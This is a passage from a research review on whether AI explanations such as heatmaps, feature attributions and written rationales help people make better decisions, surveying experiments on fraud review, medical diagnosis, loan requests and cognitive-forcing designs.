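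A newer result seems more favourable to explanations, but it can't separate their effect from that of the suggestion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002), but the baseline was again no AI. The comparison is also between different experiments, some of which may have used better AI. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory.

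### Image tasks that benefit

An average near zero can include tasks where explanations work well. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. In at least one condition, heatmaps improved performance in about 55% of these 47 studies, made it worse in 30% and had no effect in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies had mixed results.

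| What people had to do | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Find bugs or biases in the AI | Usually helpful |
| Understand why the AI confuses similar classes | Not helpful |
| Recognize everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Judge ages, tell similar birds apart, or read medical or sonar images | Mostly no benefit |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart | Helpful as feedback during training |

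Heatmaps helped most when people were judging the AI. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, students noticed that a model was using snow to recognize wolves. A developer who finds such a fault can repair the model. The same heatmap is much less useful to someone who has to classify the next photograph, and in such tasks heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was right.

The experiments in which heatmaps helped people learn categories also don't show that displaying heatmaps immediately improves decisions. People saw the heatmaps during training and then took a test, so the experiments measured what people had learned from the heatmaps, rather than whether a heatmap helps someone decide the case it explains.

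The review suggests that heatmaps help when the difficulty is knowing where to look. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of heatmap helped them choose moves, while two others made their choices worse. The experiment by Senoner and colleagues also fits this pattern, since the factory workers had to find a small defect on a crowded circuit board. Someone estimating age from a face already knows where to look, and highlighting the wrinkles doesn't help them judge what age those wrinkles indicate.

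These are patterns in a mixed set of studies, not measured averages. The review had no minimum quality standard, and only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. A study counts as showing a benefit no matter how small the benefit was.

### Shapley values in fraud review

The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is much closer to the loan example. Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including credit applications and real card payments. They always saw the model's score. For some cases they also saw a chart and reason codes based on one of eight definitions of Shapley values, and for others they saw no explanation. They chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

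The results are odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that people had better odds of a correct decision with the explanation than without it, after allowing for differences between cases and people. The eight ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed significantly from 1. They average about 0.95, so testing the definitions separately does not appear to have hidden a general benefit.

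However, the estimates are imprecise. If people get 80% of cases right without an explanation, the standard error for the definition with the highest odds ratio implies a 95% interval from about 77% to 87% correct. The experiment therefore can't rule out a seven-point gain from that definition, and it was too imprecise to detect a gain as small as Haag's average.

Three definitions did, however, raise the odds of a higher confidence rating, by 49% to 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias. The worry is reasonable because a confident analyst may stop looking sooner, but higher confidence alone doesn't show that people accepted more wrong scores. The chart that people most often found clear was not among the three, so better understanding of the chart doesn't fully explain the higher confidence.

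Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and they were no more accurate than the rest after the same adjustments. Most participants (25) had prior knowledge of Shapley values, the explanation method, but far fewer knew the subject matter. On four of the five datasets, fewer than 15% of those who gave their background said they were familiar with the field, and on the fifth, 38% did. Someone who thinks explanations need expert readers could fairly object that the study was a weak test.

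Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. A vendor would presumably prefer to find that explanations help, so the affiliation gives little reason to doubt the finding of no benefit. The team published the review measurements, but the card-payment data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the work.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

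In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed the AI's suggestion and the explanation at separate steps of each decision. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 puzzles, picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap in one half of the experiment and a written argument from the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other.

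| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the suggestion | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's suggestion raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points (p < .001). Adding the explanation did not improve accuracy further (p = .96), but it did make people more confident in their answers (p = .01), which the suggestion alone had not done.

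This pattern could have other causes. By the last stage, the students had already given two answers and may not have wanted to change again. Nobody got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so part of the extra confidence could have come from spending more time on it. The rise in confidence was also small, 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

A second experiment avoided these problems by showing all the help at once. It split 100 students into five groups of 20, one of which had no AI help. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. Unaided students got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding heatmaps, written arguments or a list of probabilities to the suggestion made no significant difference. With 20 people per group, only a large difference would have shown up. The groups also saw suggestions from different models, so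 differences between them could also reflect the models.

Cohen and colleagues then used logic questions from the LSAT, and written explanations made a large difference. Eighty students, again 20 per group, answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the suggestion | Accuracy | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
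| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Copying the suggestions can't explain this gain, because someone who accepted every one would have scored 60%, while the students with ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 72.5%. They followed more of the right suggestions and corrected more of the wrong ones, as we would expect from the error-checking argument.

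The groups were small, but the gain of 24 points is too large to dismiss as luck. If the 200 answers in each group are treated as independent, the interval is roughly 15 to 33 points. The small number of questions is a bigger limitation. Only four suggestions were wrong, and participants corrected them in 38 of 80 answers with explanations and 22 of 80 without. One or two explanations that happened to give away the right answer could have produced much of that difference.

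ChatGPT-5 also wrote more than a reason for its suggestion. Cohen and colleagues had asked it for one or two sentences on every answer option and how that option related to the argument, so a student could find something useful in its remarks about the right option even when its suggestion was wrong. The expert explanations' seven-point advantage over the suggestion alone could easily be due to chance. Those explanations came from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where they hadn't raised accuracy either.

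Fluent writing alone doesn't make an explanation improve accuracy beyond the suggestion itself. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral written explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade.

The logic questions also suit explanations better than loan decisions do, because everything needed to judge an LSAT answer is on the page. If an explanation says why an option fails, the student can check that reason against the text. A bar showing the weight given to debt offers a loan officer nothing comparable to check. The result is good evidence that written arguments can help with reasoning tasks, but it gives little reason to expect the same from feature weights.

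## Whether people catch more of the AI's mistakes

Showing an explanation may change which errors end up in the final decisions even if total accuracy stays the same, as the invented loan figures showed. The most useful experiments for this question therefore report what people did when the AI was wrong. The best of them also include errors that the explanation reveals, because an explanation that looks normal can't help people spot a mistake.

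### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues ran a trial of this kind between April 2022 and January 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, in this case with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

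The main comparison uses eight of the nine vignettes. Two had no AI help, three had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as these patients' low bone density.

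Clinicians without AI help were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only the predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They still did far worse than they would have with no AI. The interval is wide enough that heatmaps might have undone more than half of the damage from the biased models or added to it.

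This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that explanations help people catch errors. The clinicians treat such patients professionally and surely know that thin bones don't cause pneumonia. Two objections that defenders of explanations often raise, that participants knew too little about the subject or that the explanation gave no sign of the error, therefore don't seem to apply. Both groups also saw the same predictions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap.

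However, a heatmap that colours a patient's ribs shows where the model found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence. A clinician would have had to guess that the model was treating thin bones as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that part of the difficulty is understanding what an explanation is communicating. The predictions may also have looked reasonable, since older people do get pneumonia more often.

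The trial didn't test a bar labelled "age", which would have been much easier to read than a heatmap. It was also an online survey, so clinicians couldn't examine the patient or order another test. Many had probably never used such heatmaps. Someone who worked with the same model for months might notice that it kept highlighting bones, but clinicians had little chance to learn that from six predictions.

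### Easy and hard biographies

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short online biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI's suggestion appeared above each biography from the start. For 97 participants, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against the suggestion.

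Each person saw 14 right suggestions and five wrong ones, without learning how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were correct. The wrong suggestions came from a set of 14 biographies that the model had misclassified. Zhang and colleagues had first shown candidate biographies to 12 volunteers without the AI's suggestions, and dropped those where the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's. So participants who agreed with a wrong suggestion were probably deferring to it rather than making the same mistake independently.

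The difficulty of a biography depended on how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

A biography on which everyone agrees has a difficulty of 0. If people guessed and their answers spread evenly over the five professions, a would be 0.2 and the difficulty would be 1. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where only 47% did.

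People accepted more wrong suggestions on harder biographies, with or without highlights. Those who saw highlights accepted fewer on easy biographies than those who didn't, but this advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = .039 for the interaction). In the fitted model, highlights cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by more than half on the easiest biography, made no difference at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people would agree unaided, and raised the odds by roughly 40% on the hardest.

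Those estimates are rough. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two displays separately for easy, medium and hard biographies, they found no significant differences. Participants' accuracy in naming the correct profession showed a similar pattern across difficulty levels, but that interaction could be due to chance (p = .118). Even on easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answer more often than people who had no AI. Participants earned only a penny for each correct answer, so they had little reason to check carefully.

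In the maze experiments, by contrast, a highlighted route helped most on the hardest mazes, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve but has one provable answer, and the highlighted route makes that answer easy to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two professions both seem plausible. If someone teaches at a medical school and also treats patients, highlighting "university" doesn't settle whether to call them a professor or a physician. With an easier biography, a reader who is already fairly sure that it describes a surgeon can see at once that the words highlighted for "teacher" are weak evidence.

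Zhang and colleagues suggest using feature-based explanations where people supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. They are more doubtful about medical diagnosis, where they prefer explanations in terms doctors already use, such as diagrams of heart murmurs. Loan decisions are probably closer to diagnosis, because few loan officers can tell from an application who will default.

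An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, compared a task on a subject participants knew well with one on a subject they knew less about. Feature-based explanations helped participants rely on the AI more appropriately in the familiar task but not in the unfamiliar one. Knowing the subject and having an easy case both make it more likely that a person has an answer to compare with the AI's reasons, though the two differ, since a specialist can face a hard case.

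### How people decide to overrule the AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions, to learn what people do with that comparison. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and working hours. The other half matched biographies to the five professions that Zhang and colleagues used.

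Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI that was wrong on six of them. Eight of the 16 cases came with a LIME explanation. The other eight came with an example-based explanation, which showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

Chen and colleagues found three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI. The first was a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a suggestion that contradicted this. The second was about particular features. One person noticed that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that "professor" was wrong. The third was about the AI's limits, such as its weakness on unusual cases or its tendency to absorb bias from data. For example, people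 who saw that the AI had misjudged both similar cases took this as a sign that it might also be wrong about the present one.

Some explanations supported these judgments much better than others. The following results combine the counts from both tasks for the cases where the AI was wrong.

| | Feature-based explanation | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a wrong suggestion | 78 | 78 |
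| Correct when the person decided alone | 31 | 38 |
| Correct with the suggestion and explanation | 16 | 34 |

Error recovery was about 21% with the feature-based explanation, much worse than people had done alone, and 44% with similar cases, close to their unaided performance. Similar cases also raised overall accuracy to about 71% on both tasks, from 61% or less when people worked alone. The AI's own accuracy was 62.5%, and people with feature-based explanations reached 61% on incomes and 64% on biographies.

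In 18 decisions, someone who had been right on their own followed the AI to a wrong answer after seeing a feature-based explanation. In eight of them, the person admitted to having only a weak idea of the answer. In six, the explanation seemed agreeable. In the other four, the person disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

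Highlights also changed how some people read. One participant said the design led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the biography. The similar cases appeared separately, so people could form an opinion before looking at them.

Much of the advantage of showing similar cases seems to come from people seeing whether the AI had been right about them. For 23 of the 78 wrong suggestions, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. People gave the right answer for 20 of those 23, but for only 14 of the other 55. In this small sample, the AI's suggestion was wrong every time it had been wrong about both similar cases.

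Feature bars can't give this warning, because the software computes them without using true outcomes. A display that combined bars with the AI's record on similar applicants might work as well as showing the applicants themselves. For loans, that record would cover only applicants the lender approved.

Chen and colleagues had no suggestion-only condition, so the drop from 31 correct answers to 16 shows the combined effect of the suggestion and the feature-based explanation. The suggestion alone might have done as much harm. Bansal and colleagues did compare explanations with suggestions alone, and on beer reviews, explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Chen and colleagues also had a small, unusual sample, with nearly three-quarters of participants describing themselves as frequent or expert users of machine learning, and they call their statistics exploratory.

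Similar cases have not always worked better in other studies. Wang and Yin found them worse than feature-based explanations at producing appropriate reliance, and Haag's pooled estimates show no clear advantage for either. The experiments differed in how examples were chosen, which may explain part of the disagreement. A similar case that the AI got right can make a wrong suggestion look more convincing.

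### When a bad reason comes with a right answer

Recognizing a bad reason for a suggestion helps people catch the AI's mistakes only if suggestions with bad reasons tend to be wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl tested what happens when people see an objectionable reason for a suggestion that may still be right.

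Participants read 14 biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The researchers built two models that made identical suggestions for all 14. One relied on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on gendered words. Both models' errors followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. One group saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw suggestions without highlights.

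Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither kind of highlight made people better at overriding wrong suggestions while keeping right ones, but the highlights affected which suggestions people overrode. People who saw gendered words highlighted went against the stereotype more often, for example by calling a woman a professor when the AI had suggested "teacher", whether or not the AI was right. People who saw job-related words highlighted tended to reinforce the stereotype, for example by calling more men professors, including some who were teachers.

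This can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the AI labels ten women as teachers, but five of them are actually professors. Someone who dislikes the AI's gendered reasons and overrides four of the labels at random will, on average, correct two mistakes and mislabel two teachers as professors.

Schoeffer and colleagues found that gendered highlights narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women, while job-related highlights widened it. An organization might value the narrower gap for its own sake, but it came from a change in the kind of mistake people made, not from people getting better at finding the AI's mistakes. Participants who thought the AI was unfair overrode it more often, but they were no better at telling which suggestions were wrong.

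### Loan requests

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an online experiment with a task very similar to the loan officer's. In it, 288 people decided whether to accept or reject eight loan requests. The researchers compared decisions made without AI, with an unexplained AI suggestion, and with each of four styles of explanation (feature-based, example-based, rule-based and counterfactual). Along with the AI's prediction, participants saw its confidence and overall accuracy.

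Feature-based explanations didn't improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations, such as that the AI would have approved a smaller loan, raised overall accuracy, even though people found them less understandable. They did so mainly by making people more willing to follow the AI, with less mental effort, when it was right. This reduces underreliance but doesn't help people catch the AI's mistakes.

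People also relied on the AI more when its stated confidence was high. This is sensible if the stated confidence is accurate, but it makes confident mistakes harder to catch. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when shown similar examples than when shown feature-based or rule-based explanations. This is another reason not to assume that the advantage Chen and colleagues found for similar cases holds generally.

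The loan experiment offers little support for the common view that explanations fail because people don't pay attention to them. Participants gave the most weight to the loan details, then to the explanation, and the least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and found that people who scored high were no more accurate than people who scored low. But each participant judged only eight loans and so saw few wrong suggestions, which makes the experiment better evidence about overall accuracy than about whether people catch the AI's mistakes.

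### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

Some tools now explain their suggestions in sentences written by a language model. These explanations are not feature-based, since they don't measure how much each part of the input affected the suggestion. They are still a useful comparison because they are easy to read, so if people don't benefit from them, a confusing display isn't the reason.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations entered in a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community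 screeners, and the recommendations came from GPT-4.

Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased agreement further but didn't improve decisions beyond the recommendation alone. Evaluators agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues interpret this to mean that, as a rule of thumb, people treat a coherent story as a sign of a sound recommendation.

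A newer abstract of the research, which the innovation research group TECHNIS published for a webinar in November 2026, compares evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. People who saw rationales rejected substantially more ideas that the experts would have accepted, and made fewer useful overrides. According to the abstract, this happened because they relied on the persuasive text instead of checking the recommendation themselves.

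Expert opinion is an imperfect standard for ideas this new, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. The increase in wrong rejections is still worrying for an organization that screens many proposals, because nobody looks again at a good idea that evaluators reject, whereas somebody will probably discover the faults of a bad idea they accept at the next stage.

Loan officers and innovation screeners at least have some relevant experience. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, written explanations also somewhat increased reliance without substantially changing accuracy. Whether such explanations do more good than harm may depend on how much the reader knows.

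### Knowing enough to object

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main figures from a later version published in *Nature Medicine*. When the AI was right, a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with those explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

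The explanations often gave plausible reasons based on ambiguous features of the image. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border may not know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be, so the explanation sounds equally convincing whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that vague or generic rationales often convinced people more.

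Physicians were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate than the prediction alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the language model's explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw explanations. A physician who knows when to be unsure might ask for a second opinion, which the experiment's accuracy figures wouldn't reflect.

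Together with the results on easy biographies and familiar tasks, this suggests that explanations mainly help people notice errors when they already know enough to recognize a bad reason. The evidence is indirect, because physicians and non-physicians differ in many ways besides medical knowledge. Knowing the subject also isn't sufficient. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues knew it well, but apparently couldn't work out the AI's reason from the colour on an X-ray, so they couldn't reject it.

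## Whether it matters when the explanation appears

In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's suggestion before they had formed their own view, so they may have read the explanation with the AI's answer already in mind. If that is why they miss the AI's mistakes, a designer could help by letting them form a view before they see the suggestion, without changing the explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with cognitive forcing, a design meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. The method comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. These seem to improve diagnosis more than courses that warn doctors about bias.

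### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited US adults on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 199 of them, after dropping 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each photograph showed a meal in which one ingredient had far more carbohydrate than the rest. Participants used a list of about ten ingredients to pick the one to remove, then a second list to pick a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour.

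A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrate. Each replacement had two figures next to it, the estimated reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour. These figures were the explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues intended them to be comparable to the output of tools such as SHAP. The AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the next-highest ingredient, which had little carbohydrate.

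There were two immediate displays. One showed the suggestion and explanation, and the other added the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs used the same suggestion and explanation but delayed them:

- In the on-request design, nothing from the AI appeared until the participant clicked a button.
- In the answer-first design, participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer.
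- In the waiting design, a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a guess during the wait and then check it against the explanation. They expected people in the answer-first design to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them. Another group had no AI. Each participant used two designs and was scored on 12 meals in each, three of which the AI got wrong.

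The table shows how people did at finding the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Immediate displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Gave a different wrong answer | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw immediate displays chose the right ingredient slightly less often than the 10% or so expected from random guessing. Forcing more than tripled their success rate. Overreliance fell by 16 percentage points and correct answers rose by 19, while other mistakes stayed the same. So people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient, although they could have picked another wrong one from the list of ten.

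Forcing still left people well below the 49% they managed without AI. It also didn't raise accuracy over all the meals, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted it would. The pattern was similar for the whole decision, which included picking the best replacement. Over all meals, 17% of decisions were right with no AI, 35% with immediate displays and 33% with forcing. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 18%, 3% and 9%.

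The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over having them wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it.

### How often the AI has to be right

If forcing helped so much on the AI's errors and total accuracy stayed the same, it must have cost something on the other meals. The published averages imply how much. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so

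correct when the AI is right = (correct overall − 0.25 × correct when the AI is wrong) / 0.75

For the immediate displays, this gives (56 − 2) / 0.75 = 72%. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs and 40% for people without AI. Compared with immediate displays, the forcing designs therefore lost about five points on the meals the AI got right and gained 19 on the meals it got wrong.

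The better design depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share p of the meals and people behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy in percent is 72p + 8(1 − p) with immediate displays, 67p + 27(1 − p) with forcing and 40p + 49(1 − p) with no AI.

| Share of meals the AI gets right | No AI | Immediate displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 40% | 47% |
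| 75% | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 41% | 66% | 63% |

Forcing beats no AI when the AI is right more than about 45% of the time. Immediate displays beat no AI above about 56%, but they beat forcing only above about 79%.

This calculation is rough, and Buçinca and colleagues did not make it themselves. The 79% is especially uncertain because it depends on a five-point gap calculated from averages that each have a standard error of two points. It would be 71% if the forcing groups had got 55% right overall instead of 57%, and 89% if they had got 59% right. People would also probably behave differently if they saw the AI fail more or less often, as the workers judging book reviews did in Bansal and colleagues' study. The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight, which a bank or hospital would not do.

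The same averages help show whether forcing just made people ignore the AI. In the on-request design, for example, someone who never clicked was working alone. To raise success on the AI's errors from 8% to 27% just by ignoring the AI at random, people would have had to work as if unaided on about 46% of the meals. They would then have been right on only about 57% of the meals where the AI was right, but the actual figure was about 67%. So people seem to have been somewhat selective, keeping more of the AI's right suggestions than they would have at random.

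### Whether the explanation had anything to do with it

The experiment had no suggestion-only group, so it can't show whether the explanation added to the harm from immediate displays, or whether delaying the explanation helped. The forcing designs delayed the suggestion and explanation together, so the benefit could come entirely from delaying the suggestion. The results also don't show what would happen if a designer showed the suggestion immediately and delayed only the explanation.

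The explanation also gave participants little help in spotting the AI's errors. The two figures compared a replacement with the ingredient that the AI proposed to remove, and they could be accurate even if the AI had chosen the wrong ingredient. A careful participant could see what had gone wrong if, for example, there was rice on the plate but not in the list of recognized ingredients. But a participant who looked at the photograph carefully enough to notice this could have found the rice without the AI.

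In a later experiment, Gajos and Mamykina gave their meal-comparison task to 268 people, who for some of the nutrition facts answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. People's answers improved once they saw these. On later questions about the same facts, however, they achieved only 12% of the possible improvement, no better than the 16% for facts where the software had only marked their answers. They achieved 35% for facts where it had marked their answer and then explained the fact, without any AI. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance because people reflect on their own knowledge and stick to their own judgement, without combining it with what the AI tells them.

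Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as reducing what people give up by checking a suggestion. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway gives up little by thinking about the meal, whereas with an immediate display, they could save that time by accepting the suggestion. On this account, forcing and easily checked explanations both make checking more worthwhile.

Jessica Hullman, a co-author of *Explanations are a Means to an End*, discussed forcing in a 2022 post on a statistics blog. She admitted some disappointment at research that only requires interrupting people. But she argued that if the interruption produced most of the benefit, researchers should say so and not credit a new explanation or visualization. A follow-up comment, apparently also hers, adds that making people stop shows how much attention alone can achieve, which gives a baseline for judging more elaborate remedies.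 By this standard, a pause followed by a suggestion with an explanation has to lead to better decisions than a pause followed by the suggestion alone. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this comparison.

Hullman also expects the harder problems to arise when people do think but start from mistaken beliefs. A loan officer who mistakes the debt bar for a forecast of what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt will probably still misread it after 30 seconds.

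### What forcing asks of people

Average ratings of forcing and immediate displays were close in the nutrition experiment, although forcing has a reputation for being unpopular. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.9 with immediate displays and 3.7 with forcing, and their wish to use the system frequently at 3.8 and 3.6. Neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64) but didn't find the task any harder.

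The evidence for a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity is mainly correlational. People who trusted or liked their display more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues take this as a sign that people dislike what helps them. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

Cognitive forcing might benefit some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants at the median score. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

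| | High scorers, immediate | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, immediate | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

All three changes were significant for high scorers, but only the first was for low scorers. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and other people. High scorers were already better at the task. They identified the main source of carbohydrate in 67% of all meals with AI help, compared with 44% for low scorers.

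The evidence that high scorers benefit more is weaker than it sounds. High scorers gained 21 points in finding the carbohydrate and low scorers gained 17, which is nearly the same. Buçinca and colleagues also tested each half separately, and a significant result in one half but not the other doesn't show that the two gains differ.

With immediate displays, people who enjoy thinking followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 50% for people who don't. The second group found the right ingredient just as rarely, so they weren't more alert but made more mistakes of their own. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people defer to an AI because they don't like to think.

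High scorers reported trusting the AI less with forcing (3.56, down from 3.89) and wanting to use it less, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since they seem to mind forcing no more than an immediate display.

They also suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it would improve the decision most. A loan officer with forty applications would spend 20 minutes waiting if each one had a 30-second delay. If the break-even accuracy of 79% applied to loans, forcing would be worthwhile only for the kinds of application on which the AI is less accurate than that.

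People affected by a decision may like forcing more than the users do. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read descriptions of medical consultations. Their aversion to AI help with diagnosis disappeared when the doctor formed an independent view before looking at the AI's output. Their comments suggest they saw this order as protection against the AI's mistakes.

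### Answering first

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the nutrition experiment. Later researchers have mostly tested the answer-first design, on other tasks and with other kinds of AI help.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts and confidence figures together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them. The AI gave no explanation, so this comparison shows only the effect of changing when the suggestion appears.

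On findings where radiologists tend to agree with one another, those who saw the AI's suggestion first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. These differences are in the same direction as in the nutrition experiment, but they are small and uncertain. By the same arithmetic as before, seeing the suggestion first would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and the radiologists who saw its suggestion first were slightly more accurate overall (91% compared with 90%).

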